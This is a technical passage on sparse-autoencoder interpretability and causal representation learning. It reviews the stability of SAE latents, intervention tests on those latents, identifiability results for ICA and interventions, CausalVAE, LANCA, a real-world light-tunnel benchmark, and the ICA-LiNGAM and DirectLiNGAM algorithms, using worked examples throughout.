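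The unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the language model's next-token predictions. They often responded to word fragments or punctuation. The individual latents changed from run to run, but they lay in largely the same subspace. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. The latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but not the individual features in it, much as PCA finds a subspace but not the sources.

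Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to local optima. Longer training would help if the SAEs had stopped training too early, but in the GPT-2 experiment the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. This plateau is consistent with several dictionaries working about equally well, but local optima could also produce it.

### Good scores without the true features

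With artificial data, researchers can check accuracy as well as agreement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

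When some features were much rarer than others, as is typical of real activations, all four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. These results weaken any general ranking of SAE types by reproducibility, since TopK was less stable on GPT-2 but much more accurate here. They also show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

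Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some weights random, using real language models, whose true features are unknown. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The partly random SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well explanations of the latents predicted their activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few latents. A similarity of 0.8 lets a column turn by up to about 37 degrees, so these SAEs could still learn something, but the usual scores cannot establish that an SAE has found the features the network uses.

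### Testing whether a latent matters to the network

When someone calls an SAE latent a cause, they may mean that it affects the network's output. Researchers can test this by changing the latent, decoding the result and letting the rest of the network run. This intervention is precisely defined, so Omar and Sofia's dispute over what counts as an intervention does not arise.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava et al., 2024) ran this test on small language models trained on artificial languages. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so a model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. The researchers found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. They gave the model unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the latent at zero,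 its largest observed value, or the negative of that value. The model still produced the right number of expressions every time.

Menon and colleagues found the same with a latent that was active only on adjectives in a simple fragment of English. Fixing it at different values had essentially no effect on the share of adjectives in the output or on how often the sentences were grammatical. The latents correlated strongly with real properties of the input, but changing them did not have the expected effects. The model may have used other latents that carried the same information. They argue that training should reward causal effects directly, and a preliminary method that does this often produced latents that influenced the output.

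Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, began with effects instead of correlations. They gave a model pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". The indirect effect of a latent a on this preference m is

m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here x_clean is the first input and a_patch is the latent's value on the second input. The formula gives the change in preference when only that latent is set to a_patch. Computing this separately for every latent would take too long, so the researchers approximated it with gradients and kept the latents with the largest effects.

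A circuit of about 100 latents and other nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement tasks, and one of about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. Accounting for half of the behaviour with individual neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb form. In longer sentences, the circuits contained latents that detected whether the subject was singular or plural and others that promoted the matching verb. The account was incomplete, however, because the circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, and removing these errors from the main pathway between layers severely disrupted the models. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit.

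The two studies are compatible because they selected latents differently. Menon and colleagues looked for latents that tracked a property of the input and then tested their effects, whereas Marks and colleagues selected latents for their effects. But a latent that affects the output is not necessarily one of the network's own units of computation. Many directions in the activations affect the output, including combinations of the directions that the network uses. In a test of targeted edits to model behaviour, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

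### Causes in the network and causes in the world

A stronger claim is that a latent represents a cause in the world that the text or data describe. Changing the latent cannot test this, because the intervention changes only the network. Suppose a network has learned to predict births from storks, and an SAE finds a latent that tracks the storks. Raising this latent would raise the predicted number of births, correctly showing that the latent affects the prediction, but releasing more storks would not lead to more births.

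## What it takes for a latent to be a causal variable

People who work with autoencoders disagree about whether it makes sense to call a latent a cause of the data. One side says it doesn't, because the encoder computes the code from the image, and a summary of an existing image cannot have produced it. A scanned digit exists because someone thought of a number, wrote it with pen and ink, and scanned it, and no digit-reading network models that process. A variational autoencoder can also fit its data well while its latents mean nothing, because its loss has no term for causes.

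The other side replies with an ordinary vision problem. Let z be the position, orientation and velocity of an object, and x the pixels that a camera records. It is surely useful to regard z as the cause of x. Knowing z also helps predict where the object will be next, which can't be done from a single frame because the frame doesn't contain the object's velocity.

Under the interventionist definition, the answer depends on which variable we intervene on. Moving an object changes the pixels, so the object's position is a cause of the pixels. Overwriting a number in the hidden layer changes the decoder's output but not the photograph. The sceptics are therefore right that the number is not a cause of the photograph, although their opponents are right that the position is. But the sceptics go too far if they mean that no summary can be a cause. A ball's centre of mass summarises the positions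 of its particles, and pushing the ball moves the centre and changes the picture.

The remaining question is when a latent's value measures the quantity in the world. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023), causal variables differ from other good descriptions of the data in that "they are the ones on which interventions are defined".

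Experiments on the decoder alone can expose the mistake of treating one variable as two, though they can't establish this match. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) change one latent, decode the result, encode the new image and record which latents have changed. If an autoencoder spreads a periodic quantity such as an angle over two latents, changing either one changes the other, so the pair should count as a single variable. Leeb and colleagues warn that a latent can correlate with a true factor across a dataset without affecting that factor in generated images.

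### The product that ICA cannot split

Variables that cause one another should not be required to be independent, and the requirement can be wrong even for variables that don't. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) give the example of a sink and a mirror in an image, which tend to appear together even though one can remove the mirror and leave the sink. Squires and colleagues propose looking for "causally autonomous" variables, meaning that one can intervene on each separately.

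To see what goes wrong with ICA, hide the two variables of the running example. The equations are still x1 = e1 and x2 = 0.8 x1 + 0.6 e2, but now we observe only two sensors, y = Mx:

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2

Since x = Ae, the sensors record y = MAe. Because the disturbances e1 and e2 are independent and uniform, ICA recovers both of them, along with the columns of the product MA, which are (1.8, 0.2) for e1 and (0.6, −0.6) for e2. But ICA does not determine which part of the product comes from the sensors (M) and which from the causal model (A). Here are four ways to divide it, with z1 and z2 as the hidden variables.

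| Hidden model | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = e1, z2 = 0.8 z1 + 0.6 e2 | z1 + z2 | z1 − z2 |
| z1 = e1, z2 = 0.6 e2 | 1.8 z1 + z2 | 0.2 z1 − z2 |
| z1 = e1, z2 = −0.8 z1 + 0.6 e2 | 2.6 z1 + z2 | −0.6 z1 − z2 |
| z2 = 0.6 e2, z1 = z2 + e1 | 1.8 z1 − 0.8 z2 | 0.2 z1 − 1.2 z2 |

All four models give y1 = 1.8 e1 + 0.6 e2 and y2 = 0.2 e1 − 0.6 e2, so they agree on every observation. In the true model z1 raises z2, while in the others z1 has no effect on z2, lowers it, or is caused by it. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, point out that a model with independent latents, like the one in the second row, is always among the candidates. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this model the "spurious ICA solution", and note that with nonlinear mixing even the product cannot be recovered, because nonlinear ICA is not identifiable.

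The non-Gaussianity of the data provides no further information here. If x1 and x2 were observed directly, M would be the identity matrix and only A would remain, which is the case LiNGAM relies on. When the variables are hidden, we need other information about M or the causal model.

### What an intervention adds

Suppose someone cuts x2 off from x1 and drives it with a new disturbance e2′, also uniform with variance 1. The sensors stay the same, so they now record y1 = e1 + e2′ and y2 = e1 − e2′. Running ICA on the new data and comparing the columns gives this:

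| Source | Column before | Column after |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | (1.8, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| Disturbance of x2 | (0.6, −0.6) | (1, −1) |

The second column changed only in length, not direction, so x2 was the target of the intervention. The column of e1 changed direction because e1 had affected the sensors both directly through x1 and indirectly through x2, and the intervention removed the indirect route. So x1 is upstream of x2. The columns are now those of M. The intervention subtracted (0.8, −0.8) from the column of e1. This is 0.8 times the column of x2, so the causal effect of x1 on x2 is 0.8.

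ICA returns columns in arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs, so we have to match the columns of the two matrices. Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences, only the correct matching makes the matrices differ by a matrix of rank one, in which all columns are multiples of one another. If we got the sign of (1, 1) wrong, for instance, the difference would be (2.8, 1.2), which is not a multiple of (1, −1).

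An intervention on x1 is much less useful. If it doubles the spread of e1, the column of e1 doubles in length and nothing else changes. That rules out the fourth model in the earlier table, because cutting z1 off from z2 would have changed the direction of e2's column, but it leaves the other three. Squires and colleagues open with an example of this kind. They change the variance of a hidden cause from 1 to 1/4, and a model with dependent latents and one with independent latents give the same covariances as each other before and after the change.

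This explains a result that recurs throughout the field. For linear mixing with at least as many observed variables as latents, Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each latent is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to recover the hidden graph and the mixing matrix. A perfect intervention removes all influence of the target's causes on it. In our example the experiment on x2 was enough by itself, but someone who doesn't yet know which variable is the effect can't count on choosing that experiment. When d causal variables are observed directly, d − 1 interventions suffice, one fewer than when they are hidden. Leyes Carreno and colleagues extend the result to cases with more latents than observed variables, provided the disturbances are non-Gaussian.

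Many real interventions only weaken a link. Suppose the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The column of e1 changes from (1.8, 0.2) to (1.3, 0.7), a difference of (0.5, −0.5). We learn that the coefficient fell by 0.5, but not its values before and after, because a fall from 1.5 to 1 fits equally well with a different M. Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that no number of such soft interventions determines all the parameters, although one intervention on each latent reveals which variables are upstream of which.

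An intervention that changes only a disturbance, and not the link, provides even less information. According to *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), it can reveal the scale of the disturbances but nothing about the causal variables or their graph.

Even when the theory guarantees an answer, finding it may take a great deal of data. Squires and colleagues built a test from measurements of gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying different mutations of the KRAS gene. They fitted a model with ten mutations as the interventions, treated the fitted model as the truth and simulated new data from it. Their method recovered the model when given between one million and 100 million simulated observations. Their other tests, on synthetic models with stronger links, needed 2,500 to 250,000.

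### Isolating a latent in an autoencoder

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves in two steps that interventions can do for a nonlinear autoencoder what they did for ICA, provided that a polynomial generates the data from the latents.

The first step, on ordinary and interventional data together, is the result already mentioned for polynomial decoders: with the right degree and perfect reconstruction, only an affine re-coding remains. The proof counts degrees. Take one true latent z, a quadratic decoder and a learned latent ẑ. The true and learned decoders must give the same output:

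H (1, ẑ, ẑ²) = G (1, z, z²)

G and H are the matrices of coefficients. If their columns are linearly independent, we can solve for ẑ and ẑ², and both must be polynomials in z of degree at most two. ẑ can't contain z², because ẑ² would then contain z⁴, so ẑ must be a constant plus a multiple of z. Linear independence requires at least as many observed variables as the polynomial has terms, which is six for a quadratic in two latents.

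In the running example, each learned latent is now αx1 + βx2 + c, with α and β still unknown. Suppose we collect data after an experimenter has set x2 to 1, and require one latent to have the same value in every case. Since x1 still varies in these data, α must be zero for that latent, so it equals x2 up to scale and shift. An experiment that sets x1 isolates x1 in the same way. The training data don't need to record which variable the experimenter set, or to what value. The argument also requires no assumption about the graph or the shape of the distributions, so it holds even when the latents are correlated.

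Ahuja and colleagues note that a subset of ordinary images, such as all those with the same background colour, can stand in for data from an intervention. The constraint therefore identifies the variable but not the direction of the causal arrow. The difference between intervening and selecting matters for finding the direction, because setting x2 to 1 leaves the mean of x1 at 0, while selecting the cases in which x2 happens to be 1 gives x1 a mean of about 0.84.

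For perfect interventions that leave their target random, Ahuja and colleagues use the range of values instead. The pairs (x1, x2) fill a slanted parallelogram in the ordinary data, but they fill a rectangle once an intervention has cut the link between x1 and x2. Requiring two latents to fill a rectangle in the interventional data is enough to separate x1 from x2. Requiring this in the ordinary data would wrongly lead back to e1 and e2.

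In simulations with six or ten latents, they scored the codes by the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each latent with a true variable and averages the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. Training on reconstruction alone gave scores between 0.60 and 0.80. Adding one do-intervention per latent raised them to between 0.95 and 1.00. Recovery was harder from computer-drawn images of two balls, which are not polynomial functions of the balls' positions. One intervention per coordinate gave scores of 0.33 to 0.43, five gave 0.77 to 0.88, and nine were hardly better than five. This is consistent with the theory, which for general smooth mixing guarantees only approximate recovery, and only with many interventions on each latent.

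A code with no causal structure can still score fairly high on these measures. In the running example, a code consisting of e1 and e2 has a correlation of 1 with x1 and 0.6 with x2, for a mean of 0.8.

### Weaker assumptions about the mixing

Buchholz and colleagues allow general nonlinear mixing rather than only polynomial mixing, but they assume a linear causal model with Gaussian disturbances. One intervention per latent is again necessary and sufficient.

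Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the mixing to be smooth and invertible, but place no other restrictions on it or on the form of the causal equations. For two latents, they need ordinary data, one perfect intervention on each latent, and a condition that the distributions before and after intervention are not finely tuned to each other. For more than two, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each latent, and the researcher must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same latent. They tested the two-latent case on 50 simulated systems, fitting a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of intervention targets. The correct model usually had the highest likelihood on new data, and only the correct model recovered the latents.

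Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that knowing the pairs is equivalent to knowing the target of every intervention, apart from the names of the latents. They consider this unrealistic in fields such as biology, where an intervention may also target several variables at once and weaken links without cutting them. One of their examples of a soft intervention is RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity.

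Their own theorem allows all of this. It assumes additive Gaussian noise, or a related form whose variance can change, and it requires many environments in which the causal mechanisms vary enough. Even two latents joined by an arrow need eight environments under these conditions. The theorem then recovers the whole graph, but not every variable. A latent can remain mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In the running example, x1 is such a cause because x2 has no effects. We would recover x1 and learn that it influences x2, but the latent for x2 could be any of many combinations of the two.

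| Result | Hidden causal model | Mixing | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per latent |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention per latent |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Nonlinear | One per latent, not on the noise alone |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, two latents | Nonlinear | One perfect per latent |
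| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, more latents | Nonlinear | Two perfect per latent, in known pairs |
| Ng and colleagues | Additive noise | Nonlinear | Many environments, soft allowed |

Even a method that fully succeeds in this sense may not recover a variable's original units. It might return 10 x1 + 3 instead of x1 or, with nonlinear mixing, a nonlinear function of x1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that one cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention from such a representation. One can still recover the graph and the strength of each causal link, if one measures strength as the KL divergence between the joint distributions before and after cutting the link.

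### Labels instead of interventions

People may be able to label hidden variables even when nobody can intervene on them. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a variational autoencoder on images with a label for each concept of interest. One of its datasets shows a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The angles of the pendulum and the light together determine the shadow's length and position.

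The encoder produces independent disturbances ε, and a causal layer turns them into dependent latents by solving z = Bz + ε, where B holds the strengths of the causal arrows between latents. A further layer recomputes each latent from its direct causes, so that a change to one latent reaches its effects before the decoder generates the image. The labels set the mean of each latent's prior, as the auxiliary variable does in iVAE, and this ties each latent to one concept. They also help determine B, because the model is trained to predict the labels from one another using the same B.

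The resulting images changed as expected. Changing the pendulum's angle moved the shadow, and in photographs of faces, changing the latent for smiling also changed whether the mouth was open, but not the other way round. This asymmetry is only weak evidence that the arrow from smiling to an open mouth is correct. The images would show the same one-way behaviour if the arrow were wrong, because once the network has learned an arrow, its architecture can pass changes only in that direction.

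Most of CausalVAE's success in matching latents to concepts came from the labels. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 100, it scored 95.1 for the pendulum images. An autoencoder trained with labels but no causal layer scored 93.8, and a cut-down CausalVAE without labels scored 21.2. Yang and colleagues say that learning such a model without supervision may be infeasible. Their method suits a researcher who already knows the causal variables and has labelled them in the training images, because it attaches a causal model to the pixels but doesn't discover the variables.

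### Additive noise instead of labels

Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, try to learn causal variables without labels or interventions. They assume that every hidden variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. Their network, LANCA, encodes each image as a single point, because the random noise of a variational autoencoder would blur the residuals, the parts of the latents that their causes do not explain. Training pushes the residuals toward independence while learning the causal graph and the functions.

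Assuming additive noise limits how a latent can differ from its true variable. Suppose the latents match the true variables one for one and the graph is correct, but the latent for x2, an effect of x1, is the cube of x2. The spread of the cube depends on x1, so the noise is no longer simply added, and the assumption rules this latent out. Ong and colleagues prove that, given the same matching and a correct graph, the latent for a variable with causes can differ from that variable only by scale and shift. The latent for a variable without causes, such as x1, can still be a nonlinear function of it.

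But the theorem assumes that the latents are already unmixed and the graph is correct, which are the hard parts to achieve. Ong and colleagues also prove that assuming additive noise does not guarantee either. In the running example, the encoder could output x1 and x2 − 0.8 x1, which are independent, need no arrow between them, and satisfy the additive-noise assumption. This is the spurious ICA solution again, and if anything, LANCA's penalty on arrows makes the encoder more likely to learn it.

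They answer that training does not seem to end up there in practice, but the evidence is thin. They report the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. On the pendulum images, LANCA averaged 4.0, against 5.3 for CausalVAE without labels and 7.4 with them. But the true graph has four arrows, so a graph with no arrows would also score 4. On a second dataset, of water flowing from a container, LANCA averaged 4.3. Yang and colleagues draw that graph with three arrows, so a graph with no arrows would score 3.

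On the water images, LANCA's latents carried more information about the true factors than those of unlabelled CausalVAE (1.12 against 0.38), but less than those of labelled CausalVAE (2.22). On the pendulum images, they had no advantage over unlabelled CausalVAE. Ong and colleagues also added noise to the simulations to make them fit the assumption, and chose every model's training settings by comparing its results with the true factors, which a user with unlabelled data could not do. They acknowledge the theoretical limit and expect a full guarantee to need weak supervision or data from more than one setting. Other methods that use only observational data restrict which observed variables each latent can influence, and belong in the discussion of hidden common causes.

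### The light tunnel

Most of the experiments so far used simulated data, often generated to suit the method. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead tried three methods on a physical device. It is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two polarising filters on rotating frames, and a camera behind the filters. The experimenters control the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs are the causal variables that a method should find. The outputs are the camera's images and sensor readings of infrared and visible light at three positions, the current drawn by the light source, and the angles of the filters.

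Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the brightness of the lights, except where the centre of the image is overexposed. The filters dim the image according to the squared cosine of the angle between them, plus a small constant because real filters leak. The dimming alone would reveal only the difference between the two angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo that shows each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with labels could read all five inputs from new images, so the images do contain the information needed to recover them.

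Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from causal models they chose to match each method's assumptions, so the test covers only the step from causes to measurements. To see how much a real device's imperfections matter, they repeated the tests with a noiseless simulator that used a small neural network to generate the images.

The method of Buchholz and colleagues was chosen to represent those that learn from interventions. It received 10,000 images from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from an intervention on each of the five inputs. CITRIS, a method for sequences of images, received a label at every step identifying the input the experimenters had changed. The table gives averages over five runs. For CITRIS, the matched score measures how well latents predict the inputs assigned to them, and should be near 1. The mismatched score is their highest score for predicting any other input,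 and should be near 0.

| Measure | Real device | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues: mean correlation | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| The same method: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: matched R² | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: mismatched R² | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulator but failed on the real images, where its five runs produced very different graphs. The two datasets differ mainly in noise. The real lights flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the angles of the filters affect the strength of both. The method, however, assumes that the same causes always produce exactly the same image. Gamella and colleagues suggest that it may fail because it has to detect interventions in the latent space, a delicate statistical task that noise makes harder.

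CITRIS failed on both versions, so noise cannot fully explain the failure. The researchers could not find the reason. They had left out one measure that CITRIS's developers used to select models, because computing it requires the true factors.

The third method, by Yao and colleagues, tries to recover the causes that two sets of measurements share. The camera images depend on all five inputs, while the current and the first two pairs of light sensors depend only on the colours. The method recovered the colours from these measurements, even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of its theory. It failed to recover the filter angles, which should have been easier because each angle sensor measures one angle almost perfectly and the method only had to find the same angle in the images. The part of the network that processed the sensor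 readings learned its task, but the part that processed the images did not recover the angles, although a network with the same architecture could do so when given labels. The results on the simulator were about as poor.

Gamella and colleagues tried to test the methods fairly. They used the original code where they could, reproduced the developers' own synthetic experiments first, searched widely over training settings and asked the developers of two of the methods for help. They still can't rule out that CITRIS or the method of Yao and colleagues would work with a different architecture or more data. They also favoured methods with usable code, so the three failures don't show that other methods in the field would fail.

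The paper was corrected after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. One correction clarifies that different inputs to the tunnel produce different images, which matters because no method could separate inputs that produce identical images. Another fixes an error about the R² score for the method of Yao and colleagues. The corrected paper explains that, because the inputs are correlated, a method can succeed and still score well above zero on inputs that the two sets of measurements do not share.

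Gamella and colleagues regard only failure on the tunnel as informative, since success there would not guarantee success elsewhere. The experimenters made every other condition favourable to the contrastive method by using a linear causal model, Gaussian disturbances and a separate intervention on every input. In most applications, those conditions would also be in doubt.

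## How LiNGAM turns ICA into causal direction

The methods in the previous section need interventions because an unknown mixture hides the causal variables. When researchers measure the causal variables directly, the only mixing left comes from the causal links, and ICA can estimate it from observational data. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, used this approach to recover a whole causal graph, including the size of every effect, without knowing the causal order of the variables in advance. Earlier work had done the same for two variables.

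### The model

LiNGAM describes a set of measured variables, with their means subtracted, by the equation

x = Bx + e

The entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of xj on xi, and e contains one disturbance for each variable. The model makes four assumptions. Every variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus its disturbance. There are no causal loops, so we can list the variables in a causal order, where none causes an earlier one. The disturbances are independent and non-Gaussian, although Forré proves that one may be Gaussian. No two measured variables share a hidden common cause, since that would make their disturbances dependent.

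Each disturbance can have any variance, but its coefficient in its own equation is always 1. In the running example, the entries of e are therefore e1 and 0.6 e2, and the rows of B are (0, 0) and (0.8, 0).

Moving Bx to the left gives (I − B)x = e, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for x gives

x = (I − B)⁻¹e

LiNGAM is an ICA model with as many sources as observed variables. The sources are the disturbances, the mixing matrix is A = (I − B)⁻¹, and the unmixing matrix is W = I − B.

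ICA finds the rows of W only up to order, sign and scale. That is enough to separate speakers, but in LiNGAM a row in the wrong place would assign a disturbance to the wrong variable.

### ICA-LiNGAM, step by step

The 2006 algorithm, ICA-LiNGAM, starts by running FastICA. With unlimited data from the running example, FastICA returns the rows (1, 0) and (−1.33, 1.67), which recover e1 and e2 from x1 and x2. Suppose it returns the rows in the wrong order.

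| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Output of FastICA | (−1.33, 1.67) | (1, 0) |
| Reorder the rows | (1, 0) | (−1.33, 1.67) |
| Divide each row by its diagonal entry | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 1) |
| Subtract from the identity matrix | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

The diagonal entries are the first number in the first row and the second number in the second row. In the original output, one of them is zero because the row order makes e1 the disturbance of x2, which does not appear in the formula for e1. Swapping the rows removes the zero. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then restores the coefficient of 1, and would also correct the sign if FastICA had returned (−1, 0).

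The last line of the table is B. Its only non-zero entry is 0.8, the effect of x1 on x2. The final step is to find an order of the variables that makes B strictly lower triangular, with zeros on and above the diagonal. B already has this form with x1 first, so x1 is the cause.

With real data, no estimate is exactly zero. Suppose the zero in (1, 0) is estimated as 0.02. The algorithm picks the row order with the smallest sum of 1/|Wii|, which is 1.6 for the correct order and about 51 for the wrong one. B now contains a spurious effect of −0.02 from x2 to x1. For each causal order, the algorithm then adds up the squares of the entries of B that would have to be zero. The total is 0.0004 with x1 first and 0.64 with x2 first, so the algorithm still puts x1 first.

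Trying every order is practical for up to about eight variables. For larger problems, standard algorithms can find the best row order quickly, but Shimizu and colleagues knew of no efficient exact method for the causal order. They therefore set the smallest coefficients to zero, one after another, until the remaining arrows form no loop, then use statistical tests to remove arrows that could be due to chance. In simulations with ten variables and 1,000 observations, this procedure kept 81 per cent of the true arrows and left arrows in 22 per cent of the places where none existed. With 10,000 observations, it kept 94 per cent of the true arrows and left arrows in 10 per cent of the places where none existed.

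### Why acyclicity fixes the order

With perfect estimates, only one order of the rows of W leaves no zeros on the diagonal. Each variable's row has non-zero entries only for that variable and its direct causes. If we move the row to another variable's position, the diagonal entry there is non-zero only if that other variable is a direct cause, and so comes earlier in the causal order. Every misplaced row would therefore have to move earlier, but the earliest of them cannot, because all the rows before it are already in place. In the running example, a swap would require x1 and x2 to cause each other.

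Forré combines an argument of this kind with Comon's result to prove that LiNGAM is identifiable, meaning that two LiNGAM models with the same data distribution have the same matrix B and the same disturbances. Only the order of variables that do not influence each other, directly or indirectly, is left undetermined.

The argument fails if there is feedback between the variables. Suppose that x1 = 0.5 x2 + u1 and x2 = 0.8 x1 + u2, with independent disturbances u1 and u2. The rows of W are (1, −0.5) and (−0.8, 1), and neither row order puts a zero on the diagonal. Swapping the rows and rescaling them gives a second model that fits the data equally well, but with effects of 1.25 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 0.8.

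### DirectLiNGAM

Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, reach the same result by regression, without running ICA. In the running example, regressing x2 on x1 gives a slope of 0.8 and the residual

x2 − 0.8 x1 = 0.6 e2

which is independent of x1. Regressing x1 on x2 also gives a slope of 0.8, but now the residual is

x1 − 0.8 x2 = 0.36 e1 − 0.48 e2

This residual is uncorrelated with x2, but each contains both disturbances, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem they cannot be independent. When x2 is 0, the residual can lie anywhere between −1.30 and 1.30, but when x2 is at its maximum of 2.42, the residual must be −0.21. The dependence is easy to detect here because the squares of x2 and the residual have a correlation of −0.41. Ni stresses that an ordinary correlation test could not find the direction, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor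 in both regressions. With Gaussian disturbances, the residuals would also be independent of the predictor in both, so the direction would remain unknown.

An example from Shimizu and colleagues, with the variables renamed, shows how the method handles more than two:

a = ea

b = 1.5 a + eb

c = 0.8 b − 1.5 a + ec

They prove that a variable has no causes among the others exactly when it is independent of all the residuals from regressing each of the others on it. Here that variable is a. The residuals of b and c are eb and 0.8 eb + ec, and they follow a smaller LiNGAM model in which b's residual affects c's with a coefficient of 0.8. Repeating the test on these residuals puts b before c. Once the order is known, regressing each variable on the earlier ones gives the direct effects, which are 1.5, 0.8 and −1.5.

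The total effect of an intervention is the sum of its effects along every causal path. Raising a by 1 raises b by 1.5, which raises c by 1.2, but the direct effect of a lowers c by 1.5. The total effect of a on c is −0.3. The matrix B contains the direct effects, and A contains the total effects.

The 2011 version of DirectLiNGAM measures dependence with a slow, kernel-based estimate of mutual information. A faster measure, the pairwise likelihood ratio, compares the two possible directions for each pair of variables. It needs only the entropies of single variables, because the predictor and residual are less dependent in the direction where they are more non-Gaussian in total. In the running example, the negentropies of x1 and the residual of x2 add up to 0.353, while those of x2 and the residual of x1 add up to 0.049. According to *Redefining the Shortest Path Problem Formulation of the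 Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (2024), this measure is the default in the official LiNGAM software.

### Comparing the two algorithms

Both algorithms estimate the same matrix, but FastICA can get stuck in a local optimum, so different starting values may lead to different graphs. *Learning causal graphs using variable grouping according to ancestral relationship* (2024) notes that this risk grows with the number of variables. DirectLiNGAM needs no starting values and finishes in a fixed number of steps. Given unlimited data that follow the model, it always finds the right answer. With limited data, a mistake in an early step can spread because later steps use the residuals from that step.

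ICA-LiNGAM is also sensitive to units. In the estimates with the spurious effect of −0.02, recording x1 in units a tenth of the size makes its values ten times larger. The effect of x1 on x2 then falls from 0.8 to 0.08, while the spurious effect of x2 on x1 grows from −0.02 to −0.2, so the algorithm puts x2 first and reverses the arrow. Such errors disappear in very large samples. DirectLiNGAM avoids the problem because changing units does not affect whether a variable is independent of a residual.

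Shimizu and colleagues compared the algorithms on simulated data that met all of LiNGAM's assumptions. The table gives medians over five sparse networks. The error is the square root of the summed squared errors in B, so it tends to grow with the number of variables.

| Variables | Observations | Error, DirectLiNGAM | Error, ICA-LiNGAM | CPU time, DirectLiNGAM | CPU time, ICA-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
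| 10 | 500 | 0.48 | 3.01 | 15 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 67 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 100 | 500 | 5.75 | 40.77 | 2.4 hours | 46 seconds |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2.35 | 36.52 | 19.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

DirectLiNGAM was more accurate in every condition, but in the largest one it took about a thousand times as long. Supplying about half of the information on which variables influence which as prior knowledge cut the time on the largest problem from 19.9 hours to 7.5.

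Later versions are faster but still need a lot of computation. *Scalable Time-Series Causal Discovery with Approximate Causal Ordering* (2024) calculates that the work grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables takes eight times as long. Akinwande and Kolter (2024), in *AcceleratedLiNGAM*, measured seven hours for 100 variables and a million observations on a server processor. Finding the causal order took up to 96 per cent of the run time. The comparisons between pairs do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run many at once, which made the algorithm up to 32 times faster without changing its results.

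DirectLiNGAM's regressions break down when there are fewer observations than variables, and more computing power does not fix this. According to *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026), methods for large problems deal with this by assuming that the graph has few arrows or by limiting which variables enter the estimation.

### What LiNGAM adds to PCA and ICA

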